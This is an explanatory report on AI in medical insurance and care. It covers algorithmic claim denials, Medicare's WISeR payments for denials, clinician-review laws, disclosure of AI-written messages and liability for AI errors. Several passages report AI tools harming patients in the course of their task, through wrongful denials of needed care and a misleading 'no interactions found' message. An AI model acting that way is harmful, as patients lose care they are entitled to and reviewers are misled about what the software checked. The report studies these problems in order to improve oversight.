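Both accounts could be partly true. Suppose a program predicts that an 81-year-old with a broken hip will need 16 days in a nursing home. The clinician who formally decides when to end her coverage sees the prediction first and chooses day 16. If decisions match predictions in 95 per cent of cases, the program may be accurate or the clinicians may be copying it. A better test would look at patients who had a setback, such as an infection on day 10. If their coverage still ended on the predicted day, the clinicians were probably copying the program.

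The plaintiffs may get the records for such a test. In March 2026, the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a broad set of documents about its AI-driven claims processes, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. In May 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) reset the deadlines for gathering evidence and for asking to sue on behalf of other patients. In August 2026, the parties were still arguing about whether UnitedHealth could add a defence against claims for overpaid premiums, as *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) shows. No court has yet ruled on whether nH Predict caused wrongful denials.

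### How Medicare pays companies for denials

Traditional Medicare has rarely required doctors to get approval before providing a service. In January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs it, began requiring advance approval for 13 kinds of service in six states under the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model. In each state, a technology company screens the requests.

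CMS has good reason to check some of these services, such as skin substitutes, which doctors use on wounds that won't heal. Average spending per skin substitute service rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024, according to an analysis by the health policy organisation KFF cited in Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*.

According to CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), the company normally has three days to answer a request, or two if a delay could endanger the patient. Software can support an approval or a denial, but a clinician must review the request before the company denies it. The clinic can resubmit as often as it likes and ask to discuss the case with a clinician who has relevant expertise. It can't appeal until it has treated the patient and Medicare has refused the claim, so someone has to risk paying for the treatment first.

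CMS pays the company only for denials. To calculate the payment, CMS takes the average Medicare spending on the service in that area and subtracts the share that Medicare's older checks would have saved anyway. The company receives 25 per cent of the rest, adjusted for quality. If Medicare usually spends $2,000 and the older checks would have saved 10 per cent, a denial earns the company $450 before the quality adjustment.

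The company loses the payment if the clinic succeeds with a resubmission within 120 days or on appeal. CMS says in its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* that this discourages wrongful denials, because the company also bears the cost of every resubmission. But a wrongful denial can still be profitable if enough clinics give up. Suppose 3 in 10 give up and the other 7 resubmit successfully, costing the company $40 each. A denial then earns the company an average of $107 (0.3 × $450 minus 0.7 × $40), while an approval earns nothing.

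CMS audits decisions and can remove a company from the programme, but low scores for quality reduce payments by only 5 to 10 per cent, according to records that EFF, a digital-rights group, obtained by suing the agency. In the example, the payment would fall from $450 to $405 at worst. CMS's own actuary had warned that the companies would have "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible", HEALTH CARE un-covered reports. Medicare instead reimburses its ordinary contractors for the cost of their reviews, according to the Congressional Record text on Congress.wiki (2026). Several states forbid commercial insurers from tying payment for such decisions to savings, Mondaq notes.

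### WISeR's first ten months

In Texas, about 62 per cent of requests were approved at first and 84 per cent after a physician reviewed the refusals, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. So physicians approved about 22 of every 38 refused requests, or 58 per cent, which suggests they did more than sign off on the screening results. But patients had to wait for a second review of over a fifth of all requests, even though those requests met the rules.

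Washington's contractor, Virtix Health, denied more requests than it approved in the first three months, according to EFF. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that Brian Covino, chief medical officer of Texas's contractor, Cohere Health, expects approval rates to rise as doctors learn which documents to send. If he is right, many early denials were due to missing paperwork rather than doubts about whether patients needed the treatment.

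Many failures had little to do with AI. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care* (Hanson, 2026) describes letters in which CMS complained to four of the six companies. In New Jersey, 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days. Arizona's contractor had sent no decision letters by late February. Careful review by a clinician doesn't help a patient if the clinic never receives the decision. At the University of Washington's hospitals, approvals that had taken one to three days took 15 to 20, according to the Office of Sen. Cantwell.

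Patients in the six states also received fewer of the targeted services. In the first half of 2026, epidural steroid injections fell by 15.0 per cent and the other services by 19.5 per cent, compared with trends in other states, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). Hannah Neprash, one of the researchers, said they couldn't yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. The payment formula doesn't make that distinction either, and counts $450 saved on an injection the same way whether or not the patient needed it.

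CMS has since required Virtix to submit a corrective action plan for missing its deadlines, according to Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026). The Senate voted 46–50 in July against taking up a repeal. A House committee backed a bill to cut off the programme's funding, but the bill stalled, and the programme was still running in November 2026 under a funding law that expires on 11 December, Hanson reports.

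### Laws that require a clinician to deny

California's SB 1120, in effect since January 2025, lets insurers use software to review requests but does not allow the software to deny, delay or modify care based on medical necessity. Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may make that decision, after considering the patient's history and the treating clinician's recommendation.

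Other states word the rule differently. A 2025 Texas law bars automated systems from making a denial, even in part. Arizona requires a medical director to review each denial individually and use independent judgement, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation.

These laws can more easily ensure that a doctor signs a denial than that the doctor exercises judgement. At Cigna, doctors did sign the denials, and the plaintiffs argue that California law already required individual review at the time. SB 1120 is more explicit, and a doctor who never opens the file can hardly have considered the patient's history. But the law sets no minimum time for a review, so a regulator must inspect the insurer's records to find out what the doctor did. Under the Texas wording, if software flags a request and a clinician denies it a minute later, a court would have to decide whether the software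 made part of the decision.

Still, requiring a clinician's review makes mass denials less attractive even if she agrees with the software most of the time, because a real review costs money. A signature alone is almost no deterrent. Spending four minutes on each claim would have taken Cigna's doctors 20,000 hours, which would cost $2 million at $100 an hour. They spent 100 hours, which would cost $10,000 at the same rate.

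The state laws also leave large gaps because they generally can't govern Medicare, including Medicare Advantage, or health plans that employers fund themselves. SB 1120 wouldn't protect a patient in either the UnitedHealth case or WISeR, though WISeR has its own requirement for a clinician.

### Letting software approve but not deny

An insurer could let software approve requests that clearly meet the rules and send everything else to a clinician, without a recommendation to deny. If the software wrongly approves a request, the insurer loses money and the patient may have an unnecessary procedure, but nobody loses needed care because of the software's decision.

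Letting software approve some requests can also give clinicians more time to review the rest. If clinicians spend four minutes on each of 1,000 requests, they need about 67 hours. If software approves 700, they can spend ten minutes on each of the other 300 and finish in 50 hours.

Innovaccer, one of the WISeR companies, told CMS about a month before the launch that it would automatically approve every request until its software was ready, according to EFF. That avoids wrongful denials but leaves every request unchecked. A system that automatically approves only some requests would still need a sample of its approvals reviewed, and it should exclude services that are dangerous or very expensive. Ten wrong approvals of skin substitutes, at $21,200 each, would cost $212,000.

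Automation bias can return in a milder form, because the reviewer knows that every request in her queue is one the software declined to approve. The insurer can mix in some unmarked, non-urgent requests that the software would have approved. If she denies many of these, either she is too strict or the software is too lenient, and a second clinician should review the ones she denied.

The insurer could also keep saving money by approving few requests automatically and letting the rest wait. A regulator can prevent this by treating a request as approved if the insurer misses the deadline. The insurer would then have a reason to employ enough reviewers.

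### Measuring whether anyone reviewed the case

A regulator can compare insurers by how long their clinicians spend on each case, how often those clinicians overturn the software's recommendation, and how many denials are reversed on appeal. The table shows two hypothetical insurers, each with software that has recommended denying 1,000 requests.

| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median review time | 40 seconds | 9 minutes |
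| Recommendations that clinicians overturned | 10 (1%) | 350 (35%) |
| Denials issued | 990 | 650 |
| Denials that someone appealed | 10 | 65 |
| Denials reversed on appeal | 8 | 20 |

Insurer A lost 80 per cent of its appeals, while B lost 31 per cent. A would look better if the regulator counted only reversals, because it had 8 and B had 20. A's short reviews and very low overturn rate also suggest that its clinicians mostly sign what the software recommends.

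Each measure needs a check. A reviewer can leave a file open without reading it, so the log should also show which documents she opened. The overturn rate may reflect how good the software is rather than how carefully reviewers check it. To test the reviewers, the insurer can plant requests that meet the rules but carry a recommendation to deny, as hospitals can plant errors in drafts.

Since January 2026, a federal rule has required many insurers, including Medicare Advantage plans, to decide standard prior authorization requests within seven days and urgent ones within 72 hours. They must also publish yearly totals, according to *The Federal AI Prior Authorization Paradox*, a blog post from Artificer Health. The time from request to decision doesn't measure how long a clinician spends on the case, because a request can wait six days in a queue and then receive a 40-second review.

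Appeal outcomes are the hardest measure to interpret because so few people appeal. A letter from the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026) cites federal inspectors' findings that 75 per cent of appealed Medicare Advantage denials were overturned in a 2018 report, as were 95 per cent of appealed denials for post-hospital care in a 2026 report. In the 2018 report, patients and providers had appealed only about 1 per cent of denials. At that rate, about 10 of every 1,000 denials were appealed and 7 or 8 were overturned, while nobody reviewed the other 990.

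Those 990 may include fewer errors, since people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. But people also give up because they are ill or the sum is small. According to Consumer Action, former Cigna employees said that PxDx focused on treatments costing a few hundred dollars, and that the company knew many patients would pay such bills to avoid the trouble of appealing.

The regulator should therefore ask independent clinicians to check a random sample of unappealed denials against the patients' full records. If they found errors in 40 of 100 sampled denials from A and 10 of 100 from B, that would suggest about 390 wrongful denials among A's 980 unappealed cases and about 60 among B's 585. If an appeal shows that the software couldn't read scanned physiotherapy letters, the insurer should reopen every denial made for lack of physiotherapy, whether or not the patient appealed.

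## Informing patients and settling who is responsible

A patient can appeal against an insurer's denial because she receives a letter telling her about it. If software drafts her doctor's message or renews her prescription, she may never find out, so she has no reason to question the result. Telling her would fix that, but experiments show that people think less of the same advice when told that AI was involved.

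### What a label does to the same advice

In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) ran two experiments with 2,280 people. Participants read four short exchanges in which a patient asks about a colonoscopy, agoraphobia, acid reflux or giving up smoking and gets an answer. Everyone saw the same answers, but a third of participants believed a doctor had written them, a third an AI, and a third a doctor working with AI.

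People found answers with either AI label less reliable and less empathetic than answers labeled as a doctor's, but just as easy to understand. The differences were small. In the first experiment, a random person from the "doctor" group would give a higher reliability rating than a random person from an AI group about 58 times in 100, where 50 would mean no difference. In the second experiment, people were also less willing to follow advice with an AI label. The "doctor" label was false, because ChatGPT had drafted all the answers and a physician had edited them.

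Adding a doctor to the AI label didn't raise the ratings in Reis's study. This seems to conflict with the smartwatch experiment by Zhu and colleagues, where a provider's check clearly raised acceptance. But Zhu's participants compared two labels side by side and read that their own provider had verified the result. Reis's participants saw only one label, as patients reading a message at home usually do. A hospital shouldn't expect the words "reviewed by a physician" to reassure people as much as choice experiments suggest.

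Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, measured the effect of a reply's true author separately from the effect of its stated author. They sent 1,455 members of a patient panel at Duke Health replies to three imaginary messages, about a refill, a side effect and a possible cancer on a scan. On a five-point satisfaction scale, people rated replies written by AI 0.30 points higher than those written by humans, but they rated replies 0.13 points higher when they believed a human had written them.

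If the two effects simply add up, an AI reply labeled as AI-written would still score 0.17 points higher than a doctor's reply labeled as doctor-written. A hospital therefore risks little patient satisfaction by disclosing that AI wrote a reply. However, the AI's replies were longer and more detailed, and physicians had checked them for accuracy, so the result doesn't show that patients would be better off with unchecked ones.

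People who saw no label were about as satisfied as those who read that a human had written the reply. Cavalier and colleagues suggest that patients assume a human author unless told otherwise. If so, a hospital that doesn't label AI-written replies lets patients falsely believe that a human wrote them.

The wording of the disclosure also matters. Given five ways of disclosing AI, a third of respondents preferred "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools." That wording is comforting partly because it is vague, and it is misleading if the software wrote the whole message and Dr. T. only pressed "send". If Dr. T. did check the message, "Software drafted this message and Dr. T. checked it" would be clearer.

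People may also be less willing to see a doctor who discloses even fairly harmless uses of AI. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, a newer experiment with 1,276 adults, willingness to make an appointment averaged 3.61 points when the description of a doctor didn't mention AI, 3.32 when it said she used AI for administration, and 3.15 when it said she used it for treatment. A doctor who is open about AI may therefore lose patients to one who uses the same software without saying so. This is an argument for requiring every practice to give notice, since doctors who are open about AI would then no longer be at a disadvantage.

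Some patients don't want to know whether their doctor uses AI. In *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, one man compared his doctor to a plumber, whose choice of tools didn't interest him. Another wanted to know if AI had influenced his physician's opinion. A short notice about AI's role suits both patients, because the first can ignore it.

### California's notice and its exemption

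California has required notices on some AI messages to patients since 1 January 2025, according to *State Member Board Briefs* (2025). The California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024) requires hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to tell patients when they use generative AI to communicate with them about their health. The notice must appear at the top of a letter or email, stay on the screen throughout a chat or video, and be spoken at the start and end of a phone call. Each communication must also explain how to contact a human. These rules don't apply to messages about appointments and bills.

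None of this applies if a licensed provider has read and reviewed the communication. This exemption was added fairly late, and the Medical Board of California (2024) listed it in August among the bill's recent amendments. Hospitals can therefore either review their AI messages or label them. Since labels slightly reduce satisfaction, many hospitals will prefer review, which is good for patients if the review is careful.

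But the law doesn't define "read and reviewed". If a hospital sends 1,000 AI-drafted messages a day, clinicians would need 50 hours to spend three minutes on each, but less than six hours to glance at each for 20 seconds. The hospital could claim the exemption either way, and glancing is far cheaper. If the physicians in Biro's experiment had sent the drafts whose errors they missed to real patients in California, nobody would have had to tell those patients that AI was involved or how to reach a human.

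A patient who knows that software drafted a reply may read it more sceptically, so the exemption for reviewed messages removes a possible safeguard in the very cases where the hospital is relying on the doctor. The hospital can easily restore it by labelling those messages too. In place of the label, the patient does get a licensed person who has taken responsibility for the message, but only if the message names that person.

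The law also leaves out most other uses of AI. California's Medical Practice Act doesn't require doctors to disclose their use of AI to patients, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026). A doctor could follow an AI's diagnosis and explain it in her own words without mentioning the AI.

### When to inform, ask or offer an alternative

Asking for consent every time software is used in a patient's care would create too much paperwork for everyone. Stein and colleagues, who interviewed members of patient councils, propose three levels based on risk.

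| Level | What the patient receives | What the patient decides | When it applies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure | A general written notice, for example on a website | Nothing | Low-risk, reliable systems |
| Assent | A spoken or written notice before use | Whether to allow it | Intermediate risk, if refusing doesn't make care riskier |
| Informed consent | A discussion of risks, benefits and alternatives | Whether to accept it | High risk, or intermediate risk if refusing makes care riskier |

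An AI scribe belongs at the middle level because it records private conversations and may put errors in the medical record. If the patient refuses it, the doctor writes the note herself, and the patient is no worse off. But a patient who refuses a mental health chatbot shown to make psychotherapy more effective may recover more slowly. He needs to hear about that risk before he decides, and he may still refuse.

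The highest level covers AI that acts alone, but also AI whose reviewers are so prone to automation bias that their oversight is only nominal. If doctors miss most of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages as a test, the hospital should therefore arguably ask patients for consent, although California wouldn't require even a notice. The hospital could avoid this by improving the review, which would be better for patients than another consent form.

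The levels are less clear for software that is both autonomous and reliable, such as devices that screen for diabetic eye disease. Stein and colleagues write that truly autonomous systems should require consent, but also that very reliable systems may need only assent, even where the clinical risk is high. A hospital would have to decide which rule takes priority. The framework is based partly on a small set of interviews. The proposal is sensible, but nobody has yet shown that patients treated under it understand more or choose differently.

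Assent and consent both require a real alternative. A woman who can use the AI today or see a doctor in nine days may sign the form only because she is running out of tablets. The hospital could renew her prescription for ten days while she waits for the doctor. In an emergency, when there is no time to ask, the hospital has to rely on what it told patients beforehand. For much the same reason, the council members wanted to hear about AI well before any stressful moment.

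A notice can also make care safer. Participants in *Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels* valued information about accuracy, limitations, regulatory approval and whether clinicians recommended the system. For the man with the unrecorded spironolactone, the most useful information would have been a limitation. He might have mentioned the new drug if the notice had said, "This software can't see records from other hospitals, so tell us about any medicine another doctor has given you."

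### A route to a person that works

California's AB 3030 requires "clear instructions" for contacting a human, but it doesn't require anyone to answer within a given time. Patients need a contact route that is visible, free and staffed, with a deadline for responding.

The option to reach a person is visible if the patient finds it in the message itself when she has a doubt. A telephone number at the bottom of the terms of service doesn't help her. A voice agent should connect her to a person when she says "I want to talk to someone", whatever menu she is in.

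Asking for a person is free only if the patient pays nothing extra and keeps her place in the queue. If a service charges $4 for a prescription renewal by software and $60 for one by a doctor, patients without $60 have no choice. Patients also have no choice if asking for a doctor means answering all the questions again, so the software should pass on what they have already typed.

Staffing depends on how many people ask to talk to someone and when they ask. Suppose a hospital sends 2,000 AI messages a day, 4 per cent of recipients want to talk to someone, and each conversation takes six minutes. The conversations would take eight hours a day, enough to occupy one full-time nurse. But if 20 of those people ring between five and six in the evening, one nurse can answer only ten of them in that hour, so the hospital would need a second nurse in the evening rather than all day.

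With a timed route, the hospital promises to respond within a set time, such as 15 minutes for a new symptom or one working day for a question about a stable medicine, and tells patients to call an ambulance in an emergency. The hospital should measure how often it keeps the promise and count the patients who hang up. It can test the route by having staff pose as patients.

The person who answers must also be able to intervene. A receptionist who can only read out the software's decision helps the patient no more than the software does. She needs at least the authority to stop a prescription and have a clinician review the case the same day.

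### Blame for errors a reviewer couldn't catch

Patients who have been harmed want to know who is responsible, and the obvious candidate is the clinician whose name is on the decision. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, warn that holding the clinician responsible can be unfair. Just as a heat sink draws unwanted heat away from a machine, a clinician can absorb the legal consequences of an AI's errors while having little control over how it reaches its recommendations.

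They give the example of software that recommends insulin for a patient with diabetes. The doctor can accept the recommendation or replace it with her own decision. She may not know that the software is less accurate for people from some ethnic backgrounds, and its advice may make her doubt her own judgement. Yet guidance in England makes the final decision hers, and a court may hold her to account for it.

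The doctor who approved his lisinopril renewal after reading "no interactions found" is in a similar position. If the man's heart rhythm fails, his lawyer will find her approval in the log. The lawyer will have to work much harder to find out why the software displayed that line and who at the hospital decided one minute per renewal was enough.

Lawton and colleagues explain why lawyers in the United Kingdom would choose to claim for a doctor's negligence rather than sue the software's developer. A hospital is liable for the negligence of its employees, so a patient who proves that the doctor was careless can collect from the hospital. To sue the developer, the patient would have to prove a defect in software that even experts may struggle to explain. The relevant law dates from 1987 and appears not to treat software as a product unless it comes with hardware. The doctor could try to recover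 part of the money from the developer, but the contract may rule that out.

*Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* gives two reasons why it matters whom the court blames, even when the hospital pays. A lawsuit can harm a clinician professionally and personally even if she pays nothing, and a developer that never pays has little incentive to make its software safer than it needs to be to sell.

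The liability sink is an argument about how the law could work, without data on how many doctors have lost such cases. Clinicians do expect to be held responsible, though. One psychiatrist in *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* thought that if a psychiatrist trusted the machine and the patient killed himself, the psychiatrist would still be at fault.

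Lawton and colleagues would rather change what the software does. It could predict the patient's blood sugar and risk of a heart attack under each treatment, instead of recommending insulin, and the doctor and patient could decide together. The doctor could reasonably take responsibility for that decision because she would have made it. This approach suits a treatment choice in a long appointment better than 240 renewals in an afternoon.

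### How jurors judge doctors who disagree with AI

Few malpractice cases involving AI are available to study, so researchers have given invented ones to members of the public. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 1,300 people, who judged radiologists accused of missing a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest. In the first case, they sided with the patient as follows:

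| What participants read | Share siding with the patient |
| --- | --- |
| No AI | just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and participants learned how often its "normal" results are wrong | about 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake each time, but an AI that disagreed with her made her look much worse, while one that agreed made her look slightly better. Information about error rates helped her defence, so a hospital has a legal as well as a medical reason to measure them.

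The way a radiologist works with AI also affects how people judge her mistakes. In a second experiment, described in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 people judged a radiologist who overlooked a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. Nearly 75 per cent thought she had failed in her duty if she read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 53 per cent if she had also read it beforehand. With about 140 people in each group, the true difference could be anywhere from 11 to 33 percentage points. The patient suffered the same brain damage in both versions, so participants were giving her credit for a careful procedure that hadn't helped him. The experiment doesn't show whether reading the scan first helps real patients, though it may well do so.

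Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, worries that radiologists will stop disagreeing with AI because the consequences of being wrong are too serious. Doctors would then order extra scans and tests to protect themselves. Fear of legal liability, like automation bias, would lead reviewers to agree with the AI, and the hospital would not get the independent opinion it was paying for.

Treatment decisions look a little different. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 US adults about a doctor who accepts or rejects an AI's advice and whose patient is then harmed. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the test with new participants and added Germany, where courts rely heavily on medical experts instead of juries. The AI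 recommended either the standard dose of chemotherapy for ovarian cancer or an unusual one. The table shows participants' ratings of how reasonable the doctor's decision was, from 1 to 7.

| | US public | German public | German physicians |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted standard advice | 5.5 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Rejected standard advice | 4.7 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Accepted unusual advice | 5.2 | 4.8 | about 6.1 |
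| Rejected unusual advice | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.8 |

All three groups judged a doctor more harshly for rejecting standard advice than for accepting it. For unusual advice, the choice made little difference. Legal scholars had feared that malpractice law would discourage doctors from following AI advice that departs from normal practice. These results suggest that the fear was exaggerated, but they don't rule out a small penalty, because the test for equality could exclude only a medium-sized one.

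None of these participants heard witnesses or deliberated with other jurors, and every experiment included a clinician they could blame. The experiments therefore can't show how a jury would judge the maker of an acne app that prescribed on its own.

They raise a problem for one recommendation from the patient-council study. Stein and colleagues argue that a clinician who overrules an AI needn't tell the patient, since overruling it when necessary is the oversight that patients expect. That is reasonable for most minor disagreements. But a patient who learns in court that the AI had detected his brain bleed will feel that someone hid it from him. If the disagreement is about something dangerous, the doctor should probably mention it and explain why she disagrees. The patient can then ask for a second opinion while it is still useful.

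### Clinician, hospital or developer

The law can place most of the liability on any of three parties, and each choice gives a different party a reason to prevent the next error.

| Liable party | What the patient has to prove | What that party can change | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinician | That she was careless | Her own checking | She may have had no way to see the error |
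| Hospital | That its staff or its arrangements were careless | The choice of software, the time per case and the staffing | A small hospital may struggle to pay |
| Developer | That the product was defective | The software, for every hospital at once | Proof is slow and expensive |

*Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* describes a simple way to assign liability, in which the developer is liable for a tool that works autonomously and the clinician for one that only assists. This fits the eye-screening devices, whose results no clinician checks. But it gives developers a reason to call every product an assistant, since just adding an "approve" button would shift liability to whoever pressed it. The article concludes that shared liability without proof of fault would be best.

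Liability affects what a developer is willing to spend on safety. Suppose that replacing the message "no interactions found" with an accurate list of the records checked costs $200,000 and would prevent ten injuries a year, each leading to a claim of $50,000. A developer that pays a tenth of the claims would save $50,000 a year and recover the cost in four years, while one that pays all of them would recover it in about five months.

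Patients care about more than the money. In the London survey, most thought doctors should be responsible when AI is used. A doctor can do some of what patients want, such as apologise, explain her own decision and order the blood test, but she can't explain the software or make sure the next patient is safe. A developer can correct the software but has probably never met the patient, and may be bankrupt or in another country.

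The hospital is best placed to answer to the patient first. It has his records and the logs, it can treat him, and it chose the software and the working conditions. It could pay him promptly and then recover the developer's share under a contract that guarantees insurance and access to technical records. He wouldn't have to work out whether the fault lay in the code or in the one-minute review. This arrangement would also protect him against limits on claims like those in Doctronic's terms of service. A company that treats patients without a hospital would have to take on the hospital's role.

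Making hospitals pay would be hard on small ones. Lawton and colleagues cite a proposal for an insurance pool to which clinicians and developers both contribute. Hospitals could join it too. If a small hospital faces one $1 million claim every 20 years on average, it can't easily budget for the year the claim arrives. A pool of 100 such hospitals would cover about five claims a year and could charge each hospital about $50,000 annually. The pool should charge more to developers and hospitals with poor records, or it will remove the incentive to be careful.

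California's proposed AB 1979, as amended in July 2026, would shift some responsibility to hospitals and clinics. According to the Medical Board of California, they would have to take reasonable steps to ensure that professionals can exercise independent judgement when they use AI. A hospital that allowed one minute per renewal might then have to defend its schedule as well as its doctor's work. The bill would also stop hospitals and clinics from letting AI independently perform any clinical task that the law reserves for licensed professionals. The California Hospital Association and Kaiser Permanente opposed the bill unless it was amended, though the board notes that the latest changes may have affected who opposes it.

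### Price's case for relying less on clinicians

W. Nicholson Price II (2025) argues in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* that the usual arrangement of giving the physician final responsibility puts too much on individual clinicians and "poorly reflects the reality of modern medical technology and practice". According to a Michigan Law summary, clinicians are often unavailable, ineffective or both as overseers.

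Price distinguishes three places where oversight can happen. Central bodies such as the FDA test products for the whole country, hospitals test them on their own patients, and clinicians check individual results. Clinicians are left to catch whatever the first two miss, but some faults are almost invisible to them. The Regulatory Review recounts one of Price's examples, an algorithm for detecting pneumonia on X-rays that worked at the hospital where it was developed and failed at others. It had learned to recognise features of the original hospital's surroundings instead of signs of disease, which a doctor couldn't have known from looking at one image.

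In the short term, Price wants hospitals to give clinicians clear and limited tasks, with training and continuing support. In the renewal service, a doctor might be responsible only for checking whether the patient's answers suggest a new illness, while the hospital is responsible for whether the software can access a record of all the patient's medicines. The doctor could do that job in the time she has, and a court would find it harder to blame her for the rest.

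In the long term, he wants regulators to test AI as an independent tool that works with little supervision, and experts to audit random samples once it is in use. Such a system could help most in rural clinics that will never have a specialist, but only if it is safe without an expert checking it. Regulators would therefore have to test it with the staff those clinics have.

The FDA's exemption for decision support encourages developers to do the opposite, because it applies only if a professional can review each recommendation. *An Incidental Standard for Medical AI* (Price, 2026) describes how the guidance on this exemption has become an informal standard for how clinicians and AI should interact.

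The main difficulty with relying on institutions is that many hospitals can't test AI locally, which requires data specialists, computer systems and staff time. Price recognises that small and poorly funded hospitals often lack these and fall back on their clinicians, the people he wants to relieve. A hospital with 1,000 renewals a year would need three years to collect the 3,000 error-free cases needed to show a rate of serious errors below 1 in 1,000.

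Twenty such hospitals could collect them together in under two months. However, pooled results can hide a failure at one hospital, as with the pneumonia algorithm. If the software gets 10 per cent of renewals wrong at one of the twenty and makes no errors elsewhere, the overall error rate is only 0.5 per cent. That hospital could find the problem by checking 100 of its own cases, which would contain about ten errors. At five minutes per case, the check would take a little over eight hours. Small hospitals could therefore leave the search for rare errors to a regulator or a shared laboratory and briefly check their own cases for frequent ones.

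Hospitals would also need to hear about each other's failures. Price (2026), in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI*, points out that errors often go unnoticed, and that problems such as worse performance for certain groups don't fit the usual reports to the FDA. If one hospital discovers that the software for renewing prescriptions misses drugs prescribed elsewhere, the others should learn about it that week, before their own patients are harmed.

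Better testing would make injuries rarer, but injured patients would still need to know whom to call. As a condition of approval, a regulator could require developers to carry insurance and require every hospital or company using the software to name a senior clinician who is accountable for its results. That clinician would call the man with the potassium problem, tell him what went wrong, arrange his treatment and start his claim. She wouldn't be personally liable for errors she couldn't have seen.
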